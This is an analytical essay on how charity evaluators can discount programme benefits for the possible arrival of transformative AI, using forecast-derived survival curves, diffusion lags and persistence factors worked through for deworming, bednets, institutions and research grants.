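Halstead's August figures work well as an example because they are simple, although Halstead has since moved to earlier dates. Write *S* for the probability that the milestone has not arrived. It is 100% in mid-August 2026, when Halstead made the forecast, 40% in January 2030 and 20% in January 2035. If the hazard is constant between two dates, *t*₁ and *t*₂, its rate is

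*r* = ln(*S*₁ / *S*₂) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

The first period lasts about 3.4 years, so the rate is ln(1 / 0.4) / 3.4, or about 27% a year. In the second period the remaining probability halves in five years, so the rate is ln(2) / 5, or about 14% a year.

These are continuous rates, the *r* in Tarsney's *e*^(−*rt*), and they differ slightly from the yearly chance of arrival, which is 1 − *e*^(−*r*). A rate of 27% means a 24% chance per year, and 14% means 13%. At 2% or 3% a year the two are almost equal. The evaluator can use either, as long as they don't put a continuous rate into a formula for yearly chances.

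| January of | Chance of no automated coder yet |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 90% |
| 2028 | 69% |
| 2029 | 52% |
| 2030 | 40% |
| 2031 | 35% |
| 2032 | 30% |
| 2033 | 26% |
| 2034 | 23% |
| 2035 | 20% |

The rate halves abruptly on 1 January 2030 only because Halstead gave a figure for that date. A gradual decline would be more realistic because, as Tarsney noted, each uneventful year is evidence for a lower rate.

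A smooth curve avoids the jump. Grace and colleagues collected three probabilities from each respondent, each tied to a year, then fitted a gamma distribution to them and averaged the resulting curves across respondents. The distribution has one adjustable number for its shape and another for its timescale. Depending on the shape, the hazard can start at zero and rise, stay constant, or start very high and fall.

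A smooth curve fitted to only two points can be badly wrong. The gamma distribution that passes through Halstead's 60% and 80% implies about a 24% chance of an automated coder by January 2027, less than five months after the forecast, while the constant rate implies 10%. The two published figures don't support the higher number, which comes entirely from the shape a gamma curve must take to reach both points. Simple interpolation is safer unless the source gives at least three dates, including an early one.

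Neither method helps after the last forecast date. If the 14% rate continued, the chance of no automated coder would fall to 5% by January 2045. But Halstead may well think that some of the remaining 20% covers cases where the milestone takes many decades, and then the curve should flatten. The choice between these versions hardly matters for a programme whose benefits arrive by 2035, but it affects most of the benefit to a child who will work until the 2070s, so the evaluator should try both.

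### From an automated coder to a nullifying event

The automated coder is defined by what one company would give up. Its arrival would not immediately change what an extra $100 is worth to a farmer, replace the courts or cure malaria. Before AI has such effects, it has to take over the rest of AI research, match experts in other fields, get robots or willing people to do physical work, and then reach the people the programme serves.

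Forecasters disagree most about how quickly AI would spread beyond AI research. Patel argues that automating AI research would produce so much progress in a single year that AI would soon match the best experts in every field. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. They argue that AI will be held up by things that faster AI research can't supply, such as data from other fields. METR measured the speed of AI research at one company, so its report doesn't show whether that bottleneck exists. Tadepalli finds the bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have resolved the question. For a charity evaluator, this disagreement affects the lag between the automated coder and AI's wider spread more than the date of the automated coder, and the lag could easily be the larger source of error.

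A fixed lag moves every date in the forecast later by the same amount. If the effects reach a programme's beneficiaries seven years after the automated coder, Halstead's 60% date moves from January 2030 to January 2037 and the 80% date from 2035 to 2042. Until August 2033 the hazard is zero and the programme loses nothing.

A single lag is rarely realistic, because catastrophe, shared abundance and slow change would reach people at different speeds. Suppose an evaluator thinks lags of 5 and 20 years are equally likely. The chance of nullification by January 2040 is 80% with the 5-year lag and zero with the 20-year lag, which would have required an automated coder by January 2020. The overall chance is therefore 40%, but using the average lag of 12.5 years would give only 21%. The evaluator should therefore draw a curve for each lag and average the curves.

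The lag should be shorter if the evaluator starts from TED-AI, because TED-AI already covers the spread of AI from coding to other expert work. It should be shorter still if the evaluator starts from growth of 15% a year.

### Forecasts that assume nothing slows AI down

Halstead's 60% is the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues explained in August that they had been unclear about this, and that some of them had already been assuming governments would not intervene to slow AI down. They now all make that assumption because they consider it more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. This is reasonable for people who want to influence whether a slowdown happens, but a charity evaluator has to discount for the world as it will probably be. Using these numbers unchanged overstates the hazard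 in the years that matter most to fast programmes.

The correction is a weighted average. If *F*(*t*) is the forecast without a slowdown, *q* is the chance of a slowdown and *d* is how long it delays the milestone, then

chance of arrival by *t* = (1 − *q*) × *F*(*t*) + *q* × *F*(*t* − *d*)

A 20% chance of a two-year delay lowers Halstead's probability of arrival by January 2030 from 60% to 54%, and the annual hazard up to that date from 27% to 23%. The probability by 2035 falls only from 80% to 79%. The annual hazard between the two dates rises slightly, to 15%, because the delay moves some of the probability from before 2030 into that period.

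In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports on a panel that the funder Macroscopic Ventures commissioned from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group. The panel estimated a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, whether voluntary or imposed by governments, would delay TED-AI by at least a year. Oscar sampled delays from the panel's combined forecast and added them to the AI Futures Project's November curves. The average delay was about eight months, and the median dates for TED-AI became seven to nine months later.

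A delay of even a few months can raise the survival probability substantially when the curve is steep. In Oscar's example, someone's chance of no TED-AI by the end of 2028 rises from about 20% to about 40% once they allow for slowing. This doubles the value of benefits that depend on TED-AI not having arrived by then.

Oscar's adjustment assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however soon TED-AI would otherwise arrive, which may be wrong. Longer timelines give governments more time to pass laws, while shorter ones are more frightening and could provoke a faster response. Oscar expects the first effect to be stronger. If so, the fastest scenarios need less correction than the slower ones. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year one also varied widely, from 17% to 80%.

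### The chance that it never arrives

The expert panel's forecast has a different condition attached. "A median of 2050" sounds like a 50% chance by 2050, but the experts gave that date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which they consider only 80% likely. To remove the assumption, multiply each probability by 0.8:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance | Yearly hazard since previous date |
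|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. By 2065 the chance that AGI has not arrived is 40%, but someone who overlooked the condition would put it at 25%, which is a large error when valuing benefits due in the 2060s.

The multiplication is approximate, because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, which may have come from different experts. The remaining 20% includes both AGI after 2100 and no AGI at all, but the difference doesn't matter for ordinary programmes, whose benefits will have ended by 2100.

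The forecast date also includes some delay, because it is when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and experts might take years to agree about a system that is already changing the economy. But the definition covers only non-physical work, so poor farmers might feel little effect even after the panel agrees. The evaluator still has to add a diffusion lag, but a slightly shorter one than if the panel had forecast the system's first release.

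### Two numbers that don't belong on the same curve

Erdil's figures appear to be the two dated probabilities the procedure needs. From late November 2026, a 20% chance before 2029 and a 50% chance by 2040 would give a hazard of about 11% a year until 2029 and about 4% a year afterwards. Readers could easily take this drop as a belief that AI will either take off very soon or settle into a slower pace.

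Erdil may believe something like that, but we can't infer it from these numbers, because they describe different events. The 20% is for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that it outdoes every human expert, while the 2040 median is for full automation. An explosion could come years before robots replace the last builders and nurses, and full automation could arrive gradually without any explosion. Erdil hasn't given a probability for full automation by 2029 or for an explosion by 2040.

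Even the 20% is less definite than it looks. It appears in Patel's introduction and refers to the period before 2029, roughly two years. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years to a closely related event, in which AI systems speed up their own development by using a fixed stock of computing power ever more efficiently. The low end of that range implies a hazard of 3.5% a year, about a third of the figure above.

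For a benefit that full automation would end, the safe course is to use the 2040 median alone and leave the 20% out.

### When the forecast gives only a median

With only a median to go on, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the curve, and the simplest is a constant hazard. If the yearly chance of arrival is *h*, the chance of no arrival after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At the median this equals one half, so

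*h* = 1 − 2^(−1/*n*)

Erdil's median for full automation is about 13 years away, which gives *h* = 1 − 2^(−1/13), or 5.2% a year. The continuous version, ln(2) / *n*, is easier to remember because dividing 69 by the number of years to the median gives the rate in per cent.

If the hazard is constant, the median determines every other date on the curve. The 10% date comes 15% of the way to the median, and the 75% date is twice as far away as the median. If the source gives either date, the evaluator can check the fit. The panel's overall curve for AGI reaches 50% in about 31 years and 75% in about 63, so a constant hazard fits it well. It also fits the survey by Grace and colleagues, where the 10% dates come 17% and 15% of the way to the medians.

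The shortcut fails when the hazard is very low at first, as it is with a diffusion lag. Halstead's curve with the seven-year lag has a median about nine and a half years after the forecast. A constant hazard with the same median gives only a 60% chance of survival at year seven, when the correct figure is 100%. At year 20 it gives 23% instead of 11%, assuming that the 14% rate continues after 2035. The shortcut therefore undervalues programmes that pay off within a few years and overvalues those that pay off late. Applying it to the AI milestone and then adding the lag fixes this problem.

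The shortcut also fails if the forecast gives a large probability that the milestone never arrives. Under a constant hazard the milestone arrives eventually, and the chance that it is still to come halves with every further *n* years. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of transformative AI within 10 years and a 30% chance that it never comes. The shortcut is reasonable for the first decade, but after 20 years it gives only a 25% chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived. That is too low, because this person's forecast never falls below 30%.

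A few standard curves that don't depend on any one forecaster make programmes easier to compare. The short, medium and long reference curves, each with a constant hazard, have medians of 5, 15 and 40 years from now. They are illustrations, not forecasts, and they include no diffusion lag.

| Reference curve | Median | Continuous rate | Yearly chance | Not yet arrived after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
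|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 years | 13.9% | 12.9% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Medium | 15 years | 4.6% | 4.5% | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| Long | 40 years | 1.7% | 1.7% | 84% | 71% | 50% |

The panel's AGI forecast lies between the medium and long curves, and Erdil's median for full automation is slightly earlier than the medium curve's. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues is earlier than all three curves. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, compared with about 15% on the short curve. But if TED-AI took three or four years to change the beneficiaries' lives, the median date of that change would be close to the short curve's median.

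## Calculate how much of each intervention's value remains

To calculate the persistence factor, multiply each year's benefit by that year's survival probability, add up the results, and divide by the total benefit without any adjustment:

persistence factor = Σ *B*ₜ*S*ₜ / Σ *B*ₜ

where *B*ₜ is the benefit in year *t* and *S*ₜ is the survival probability.

Suppose a health programme delivers equal benefits in each of the next three years. On the short reference curve, whose median is five years away, the survival probabilities at the middle of each year are 93%, 81% and 71%. These average 82%, so the persistence factor is 0.82. Using end-of-year probabilities would give 0.76, because it treats each year's benefits as if they all arrived at the end of the year. This difference matters for programmes that deliver benefits quickly, but it changes the result for a 40-year programme by less than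 0.01.

When the hazard rate *r* is constant and the benefits are even from year *a* to year *b*, one formula replaces the spreadsheet:

persistence factor = (*e*^(−*ra*) − *e*^(−*rb*)) / (*r*(*b* − *a*))

The table applies this calculation to three programmes. It assumes that the arrival of transformative AI ends the whole benefit at once and that the evaluator does no other discounting.

| Programme | When the benefits arrive | Short curve | Medium curve | Long curve |
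|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast health programme | Years 0 to 3 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Income gains from deworming | Years 8 to 48 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Stronger public institution | Years 5 to 55 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

The health programme keeps most of its value under all three curves. The value of deworming differs tenfold between the short curve and the long one, so its evaluator has to take a view on AI.

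### Add the lag, the surviving share and ordinary discounting

A diffusion lag of *L* years moves each survival curve *L* years later and sets the survival probability to 100% for the first *L* years. A ten-year lag raises the deworming figures to 0.23, 0.50 and 0.75. The short curve gains the most proportionally because its survival probability halves every five years, so a ten-year lag makes the probability in any year after the tenth four times as high.

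If *P* is the persistence factor with full nullification, including any lag, and *k* is the surviving share, then the programme keeps

*P* + *k*(1 − *P*)

With no lag and a surviving share of 20%, deworming on the medium curve keeps 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.69, or 0.45.

An evaluator who also discounts for ordinary reasons should multiply each year's benefit by both the survival probability and the ordinary discount factor, then add up the years. Calculating the two adjustments separately and multiplying them gives the wrong answer. At 4% a year, 40 years of deworming gains shrink to the equivalent of 14.7 undiscounted years. Multiplying 14.7 by the medium curve's 0.31 gives 4.6 years, but the year-by-year calculation gives 5.7. The shortcut is about a fifth too low because the 4% rate has already reduced the value of later benefits, which are the ones AI is most likely to eliminate. Under the medium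 curve, 39% of the discounted value remains, compared with 31% of the undiscounted value.

### Avoid counting AI twice

GiveWell discounts future income at 4% a year. Of this, 1.4 percentage points are for temporal uncertainty, the chance that major events upset the expected benefits. OscarD points out that transformative AI would be such an event. Applying an AI survival curve on top of the full 4% may therefore deduct the same risk twice.

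On the medium curve, the deworming gains are worth 5.7 years at the full 4% rate and 7.4 years if the evaluator first removes the whole 1.4-point component. Wars and political upheavals can also disrupt a programme's benefits, so part of the component should stay, and the right figure lies between the two. An evaluator who doesn't know how much of the component is about AI can report both figures.

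Double counting can also occur if the benefit stream already includes the effects of AI. Suppose a malaria forecaster expects deaths to fall sharply in the 2030s because AI will help design better vaccines. A bed-net programme evaluated with that forecast already has smaller benefits in those years, and a survival curve would reduce them again. The benefit stream should assume no transformative AI, so that only the survival curve accounts for its arrival.

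### A child's life and a bednet

Suppose a programme prevents the death of a child who then lives 60 more years. If the evaluator discounts those years like 60 years of extra income, 34% of them remain under the medium curve, or about 20 years. This discount would be right only if transformative AI made it irrelevant whether the child was alive.

Now suppose that only a catastrophe ends the benefit, and there is a 10% chance of one when AI arrives. In the other 90% of cases, the child lives all 60 years. The persistence factor is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.34, or about 0.93. This follows the rule Greaves proposes for discounting deaths.

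If catastrophe is the only threat, the arrival date hardly matters. The child's life keeps 0.91 of its value on the short curve and 0.96 on the long one, compared with 0.12 and 0.62 under full nullification. Even with a 50% chance of catastrophe, it would keep 0.67 on the medium curve. AI could also raise the factor above 1. If it gave the child ten extra years of life whenever it arrived safely during those 60 years, the factor on the medium curve would be 1.07.

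These figures start from the date when the death would have occurred, but a bednet takes time to prevent a death, and transformative AI might arrive first. The three-year case covers this possibility. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) estimates that a net gives effective protection for about two years in most countries. The World Health Organization usually recommends three years between distribution campaigns. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2025), which explains a large grant for net campaigns in four African countries, gives a lower estimate of 1.2 to 1.6 years.

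Spreading the benefit over three years is therefore slightly pessimistic. With two years of protection, the factor on the short curve rises from 0.82 to 0.87, and with 1.2 years it reaches 0.92. If AI's effects took at least three years to reach villages with malaria, this loss would disappear.

GiveWell also attributes roughly 25–40% of bednets' modelled value to a slower benefit, higher income in later life. In Uganda, 32% of the value comes from higher income and 68% from preventing deaths.

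This calculation assumes that the net's income gains follow the same schedule as those from deworming, and that the only threat to the lives it saves is a 10% chance of catastrophe. GiveWell already discounts the income gains, so their factor on the medium curve should be 0.39, from the year-by-year calculation, rather than 0.31. Lives saved make up 0.68 of the net's value and income gains make up 0.32, so the net keeps 0.68 × 0.93 + 0.32 × 0.39, or 0.76, of its value. It keeps 0.65 on the short curve and 0.87 on the long curve.

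On the medium curve, this adjustment also halves the share of the net's value that comes from later income, from 32% to 16%. GiveWell is nervous about how much of its estimate depends on the income gains, because the evidence for them is speculative. An evaluator who expects transformative AI soon relies on that evidence much less.

### Does deworming really pay from year 8 to year 48?

The deworming schedule comes from a 2022 reading of GiveWell's model. A year later, Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, confirmed in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* that the model has children entering the labour force eight years after treatment and benefiting for 40 years from then.

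GiveWell does not appear to have revised the schedule since. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) assessed past deworming grants in India without revisiting the assumptions about lifetime income. GiveWell (2025) recommended another deworming grant in May 2025, but said that deworming was no longer a high priority and that it had not updated its cost-effectiveness analysis. GiveWell (2026) lists current top-charity models for nets, seasonal malaria medicine, vitamin A and payments that encourage vaccination, but not for deworming. The 8-year delay and 40-year duration are still the best published figures, but they come from a model that GiveWell has largely stopped maintaining.

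Most corrections to that model would leave the persistence factor unchanged, because only a change in the timing of benefits affects it. In the Kenyan trial GiveWell relies on, deworming raised income by roughly 10%, but GiveWell's best guess for the true effect is about 1.4%. GiveWell also thinks its model probably overestimates the value of further treatment in Kenya, where the share of people with intestinal worms fell from 32% in 2012 to 6% in 2021–22. Such corrections shrink every year's benefit by the same proportion, so they cancel out when the evaluator divides one total by the other.

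One such change is the wait between a funding decision and the treatment. The May 2025 grant pays for deworming in Kenya in 2027, so the income gains would begin about ten years after the decision. Those two years of waiting lower the factor from 0.31 to 0.29 on the medium curve and by about a quarter on the short curve. Year 0 should be the year the funder commits the money, because transformative AI could arrive while the programme prepares.

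The gains may also fade as the children grow older. Researchers followed up participants in the Kenyan trial about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment, and the measured effect on earnings fell from each follow-up to the next. GiveWell had treated the three results as noisy estimates of one constant effect. After criticism from the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, Cohen gave equal weight to the possibility that the decline was real.

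The evidence for a decline is weak. The confidence intervals are wide, many participants were still in school at the first follow-up, and the researchers only began counting farming profits at the second. Cohen also looked at ten other long-term studies of childhood programmes or conditions. Three suggested that the effects fell over time, two suggested that they rose, and five were mixed.

Cohen estimates that, if the decline is real, deworming raises income by about 1.6% at year 10, 1.5% at year 15 and 1.3% at year 20, with the same trend continuing afterwards. Giving this declining effect half the weight lowers the estimated value of deworming by 10%. But it also puts a larger share of the benefits in earlier years, which raises the persistence factor on the medium curve from 0.31 to about 0.33.

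Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* argues that the decline is much faster, at 12% a year, which would reduce the total gain by 60%. In the table, the constant version's value without AI is set at 100, and the decline is assumed to start when the child begins work.

| | No AI adjustment | Long curve | Medium curve | Short curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gain for 40 years | 100 | 63 | 31 | 6 |
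| Gain that falls by 12% a year | 40 | 31 | 20 | 6 |

Without AI, more than half of the programme's value depends on whether the gain stays constant or fades. On the short curve this makes almost no difference, because the fading gain starts about twice as large and those first years of work are almost the only ones likely to count. The AI adjustment also puts more weight on the period that researchers have observed. Without it, 30% of the constant gain falls before year 20, when the latest follow-up took place. With it, the share of the remaining value that falls before year 20 is about half on the medium curve and about four-fifths on the short curve.

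Income may not be the right benefit to measure. GiveWell's *Combination Deworming (Mass Drug Administration Targeting Both Schistosomiasis and Soil-Transmitted Helminths)* (2013) considers the evidence for short-term health benefits thin. On that view, deworming has little fast benefit to offset the loss of later income. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024) acknowledges that most other deworming funders GiveWell has encountered treat the programme as a health intervention. If worms cause more childhood illness than GiveWell thinks, deworming has a fast benefit that would keep much more of its value after the AI discount than later income would.

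### Public institutions

A tax authority that starts working properly in year 5 and continues until year 55 provides 50 years of benefit if AI never disrupts it. Its expected benefit is 15.5 years on the medium curve and 3.6 years on the short curve.

Making the institution last longer adds little. On the medium curve, extending its working life from 50 to 100 years would add only 1.5 years of expected benefit, while opening it two years earlier would add 1.7. A funder who delays opening by two years to perfect a charter meant to last a century may therefore lose more than the charter adds, unless it also raises the chance that the institution survives AI's arrival.

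The tax authority might not last 50 years even without AI, because governments close offices for other reasons. Greaves makes a similar point about a health programme whose success depends on a hospital providing follow-up treatment 20 years later, when the hospital may no longer exist. The estimate of yearly benefits should include such risks. If there is a 2% chance each year that a government dismantles the tax authority, its expected working life is 31.5 years without AI and 11.5 with the medium curve. AI therefore removes 63% of its value, compared with 69% for one certain to last 50 years without AI, although the less secure authority is still worth less in total.

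The share of the benefit that survives AI's arrival makes an even larger difference. On the medium curve, the tax authority keeps 0.31 of its value if AI's arrival makes it useless, 0.65 if half of each later year's benefit survives, and 1.14 if AI tools make a competent tax authority 20% more valuable than before.

### Research

A research grant's value comes only from making a discovery happen sooner. If a funded team reaches a result in year 5 that someone else would have reached in year 25 without the grant, the grant provides 20 years of benefit.

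If AI can reproduce the result as soon as it arrives, the grant has no benefit if AI arrives before year 5, and seven years of benefit if it arrives in year 12. Arrival after year 25 makes no difference, because the other researchers would already have made the discovery. Averaged over all arrival dates, the grant provides 3.4 years of benefit on the short curve, 10.4 on the medium curve and 15.5 on the long one.

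The grant's benefit lasts only for the 20 years until other researchers would have produced the same result. If the evaluator instead credits it with 50 years of use, from year 5 to year 55, the medium curve leaves 15.5 years, half as much again as the correct 10.4, even after allowing for AI. The 20-year wait must be an estimate of how long others would take without transformative AI, or the calculation counts AI twice. More ordinary AI tools can shorten the wait before transformative AI arrives. If they cut it from 20 years to 12, the grant's expected benefit on the medium curve falls from 10.4 years to 7.3.

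The time a drug spends in clinical trials may not much affect the remaining value of a grant to discover it. If the funded molecule and the one AI would have found both need eight years of trials, each reaches patients eight years after its discovery, and the gap between them stays the same. If AI also shortens the trials for its own molecule, the gap narrows and the grant is worth less.

If AI is close, modest but quick projects become more attractive. For example, a project that finishes in year 2 might bring a finding forward by only 12 years, while the slower grant above brings one forward by 20. If each year is equally valuable, the slower project is worth more without AI (20 years to 12) and on the medium curve (10.4 to 8.4), but the quicker project is worth more on the short curve (4.4 to 3.4).

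### Which assumptions matter most

The lag and the surviving share both depend on how AI turns out, so the table shows a separate calculation for each outcome, using deworming on the medium curve. The probabilities, lags and surviving shares are illustrative.

| Outcome | Probability | Lag | Surviving share | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10% | None | 0% | 0.31 |
| Shared abundance, with income no longer coming from wages | 50% | 5 years | 0% | 0.40 |
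| Slow or unequal change | 40% | 30 years | 50% | 0.93 |

The weighted average is 0.60, almost twice the 0.31 that deworming keeps when AI's arrival ends the whole benefit immediately. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them deserve the most work:

| Change | Value kept |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 |
| Benefits arrive in years 0 to 3 | 0.99 |
| Abundance takes 15 years to reach the worker instead of 5 | 0.70 |
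| Abundance has a 70% probability and slow change 20% | 0.49 |
| No benefit survives slow change | 0.57 |
| Abundance comes through higher wages, so the whole gain survives it | 0.90 |
| Short curve | 0.41 |
| Long curve | 0.79 |

The remaining value depends most on when the benefits arrive. If they arrived within three years, even the short curve would reduce their value only slightly, because abundance and slow change would both come too late to affect them.

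The surviving share under abundance matters much more than the share under slow change, which hardly affects the result because with a 30-year lag most of the worker's career is over before AI's effects arrive. Under abundance, if the new income comes through wages, the programme keeps 0.90 of its value instead of 0.60. That is a bigger improvement than moving the median arrival date from 15 years away to 40. For an evaluator of deworming, finding out where poor families' income would come from after AI arrives could be more useful than narrowing the estimate of the arrival date by another decade.

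## Carry uncertainty about the arrival date through the calculation

Deworming keeps 0.06 of its value on the short curve, 0.31 on the medium curve and 0.63 on the long one. An evaluator who doesn't know which curve is right can get a single figure by averaging these persistence factors, weighting each by the probability that its curve is correct. With equal weights, deworming keeps 0.33 of its value, assuming AI's arrival ends the whole benefit at once.

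Averaging the survival curves first gives the same answer. If *w*ⱼ is the weight on curve *j*, *P*ⱼ the persistence factor under it and *S*ⱼₜ its survival probability in year *t*, then

Σ *w*ⱼ*P*ⱼ = Σ *B*ₜ(Σ *w*ⱼ*S*ⱼₜ) / Σ *B*ₜ

Averaging the survival curves first gives the same answer as valuing a programme under each curve and then averaging the values, because the calculation only multiplies survival probabilities by fixed benefits and adds them up. Someone evaluating many programmes will save time by averaging the curves once and using the result for all of them.

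### Shortcuts that give the wrong answer

Other ways of combining the three curves look just as reasonable, but give very different results for a slow programme:

| Method | Deworming | Fast health programme |
|---|---|---|
| Average the values under the three curves | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Average the hazard rates (6.7% a year) and use one curve | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Average the medians (20 years) and use one curve | 0.41 | 0.95 |
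| Count everything before the combined median (about 13 years) and nothing after it | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The cut-off does worst on deworming. It counts the income gains from year 8 to year 13 in full, although the chance that AI has already ended them rises from 37% to 50% over those years. It then counts none of the gains from the next 35 years, although there is an 18% chance that AI still has not arrived by the end of that period.

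Averaging the medians errs in the other direction, because a single very late date can dominate the average. If the long curve's median were 400 years away instead of 40, the average median would be 140 years and deworming would appear to keep 0.87 of its value. The correct average would be 0.44, because AI would still arrive fairly soon under two of the three curves.

These errors can distort a comparison between programmes. Suppose the health programme and deworming looked equally good before the adjustment. After a correct adjustment, the health programme is worth 2.7 times as much as deworming. Using the averaged hazard rate raises that to 4.5 times, and using the cut-off raises it to nearly eight.

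### Why an average hazard rate is too pessimistic

At year 40, raising the hazard from the long curve's 1.7% to the medium curve's 4.6% lowers the survival probability by 34 percentage points. Raising it again to the short curve's 13.9% is a much bigger increase, but it lowers survival by only another 15 points because the probability is already low. A graph of survival against the hazard rate is therefore convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening.

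Jensen's inequality applies to any convex function. It states that the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average input. Here, the average of the three survival probabilities is always at least as high as the survival probability at the average hazard, and the gap grows with time:

| Year | Average of the three survival curves | Survival at the average hazard | Effective hazard of the averaged curve |
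|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 57% | 51% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 39% | 26% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 22% | 7% | 2.5% |

The last column shows the averaged curve's yearly risk, which falls for the reason Tarsney gave, even though each of the three curves has a constant yearly risk. After 20 years without transformative AI, the short curve's weight has dropped from 33% to 5%. Most of the weight is then on the long curve, so the averaged curve's yearly risk approaches the long curve's 1.7%. If the evaluator also includes a curve on which transformative AI never arrives, the averaged curve's yearly risk eventually falls towards zero.

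Economists know this result from long-term interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considered projects such as limiting climate change, whose benefits arrive over centuries, when nobody knows what return investments will earn. He argued that the evaluator should average the discount factors, meaning today's value of a future dollar under each possible rate, rather than the rates themselves. The effective rate then falls over time from the average towards the lowest rate considered possible, because the discount factors for higher rates shrink faster and contribute less and less to the average.

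The economist Christian Gollier reached the opposite conclusion by an equally plausible method. He averaged how much a dollar invested today would grow, which made the effective rate rise towards the highest possible rate. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, showed that weighting each scenario by how much an extra dollar would matter in it makes the two methods produce the same rate, which still declines.

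This dispute does not apply to AI survival curves. Gollier's puzzle arises because people can move money between dates at an uncertain return, and nobody can move a survival probability that way. If three curves are equally likely, the chance that AI has not arrived by year 20 is the average of the three curves' values for that year, by the rules of probability.

### What this does to GiveWell's 4%

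OscarD made the same point about GiveWell's discount rate in 2022, in a companion to the post on AI timelines. GiveWell uses its best guess of 4% as though it were certain. OscarD suggested three illustrative alternatives, all centred on 4%: equal chances of 2% and 6%, a binomial distribution, and equal chances of every rate from 0% to 8%. OscarD estimated that modelling the uncertainty could raise the cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by 10% or more.

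If deworming produces yearly gains from year 8 to year 48, it is worth 12% more under the split between 2% and 6% than if the discount rate is certain to be 4%. It is worth 22% more if every whole-number rate from 0% to 8% is equally likely, mostly because of the very low rates. OscarD argued only that complete confidence in 4% is wrong, and didn't defend any of these distributions.

The arguments in the two posts partly offset each other. In the post on timelines, raising the rate to 7% would cut the value of deworming by about 45%. Someone who accepts both arguments might instead put equal weight on rates of 4% and 10%, which also average 7%, but the cut is then only 33%. Uncertainty therefore reduces the AI discount on slow programmes but does not remove it.

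Neither GiveWell nor its reviewers seem to have rejected the argument. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, which GiveWell commissioned in 2023, OscarD asked why the review hadn't mentioned the companion post. A reviewer replied that the post's points were valid, but that Rethink Priorities and GiveWell had agreed to leave this aspect of discounting out of scope. Although GiveWell has limited staff time and a more complicated model brings more chances of error, averaging three survival curves adds only a few columns to a spreadsheet.

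### When the date, the outcome and the lag are related

Weitzman assumed that a project's payoff is uncorrelated with the state of the world. That assumption may fail for AI. The calculation also includes the chance of catastrophe and the diffusion lag, and either could depend on when AI arrives. If so, averaging each input separately and then combining the averages gives the wrong answer.

Transformative AI is probably more dangerous if it arrives early. Lifland and colleagues argue that AI companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the goals they intend if one arrives in 2027. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it that year. More time would allow more safety research and perhaps an international agreement.

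An early arrival could instead be a sign that alignment has gone better than expected. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead suggested that alignment problems might delay the automated coder, since companies get less use out of AI they can't trust.

The lag is just as uncertain. If AI improves explosively, it may both arrive early and spread quickly, because it could design the robots and run the factories needed to spread it. But if it arrives early, more villages will still lack electricity and more clinics will still lack staff, which could slow its spread.

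The deworming example with three outcomes shows how much this matters. It gave catastrophe a 10% chance, shared abundance 50% and slow change 40%. Suppose those are averages, and the chances are 20%, 70% and 10% on the short curve and 0%, 30% and 70% on the long curve. The lags and surviving shares stay the same.

| | Short curve | Medium curve | Long curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chances on every curve | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
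| Early arrival makes catastrophe and abundance likelier | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| The reverse pattern | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The average moves by only 0.05 in either direction, but the spread changes a lot. When early arrival goes with rapid change, the value that deworming keeps differs almost fivefold between the short and long curves. The arrival date hardly matters if early arrival goes with slow change instead.

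The effect on the value of saving a life is also small. If catastrophe is the only threat and has a 15% chance on every curve, a child's remaining 60 years lose about 10% of their value. If the chance is instead 30% on the short curve, 10% on the medium and 5% on the long, they lose about 12%.

Once several inputs depend on one another, it is easier to simulate possible futures than to look for a formula:

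1. Pick an arrival curve at random, according to the weights.
2. Draw an arrival date from it. With a constant hazard *r*, pick a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and set the date to −ln(*u*)/*r* years from now.
3. Pick an outcome, using chances that depend on that date.
4. Draw a diffusion lag that suits both the outcome and the date.
5. Count each year's benefit in full until the date plus the lag, and multiply it by the surviving share afterwards. Apply any ordinary discount factor to each year as well.
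6. Repeat 10,000 times, average the totals, and divide by the total without AI.

For example, suppose the first draw gives the medium curve and a *u* of 0.40. AI then arrives after 19.8 years. If the outcome is abundance with a five-year lag and no surviving share, the gains stop after 24.8 years. By then deworming has produced 16.8 of its 40 years of gains, so this draw contributes 0.42. With 10,000 draws, the random error in the average is at most about 0.005, as long as no draw exceeds the original benefit.

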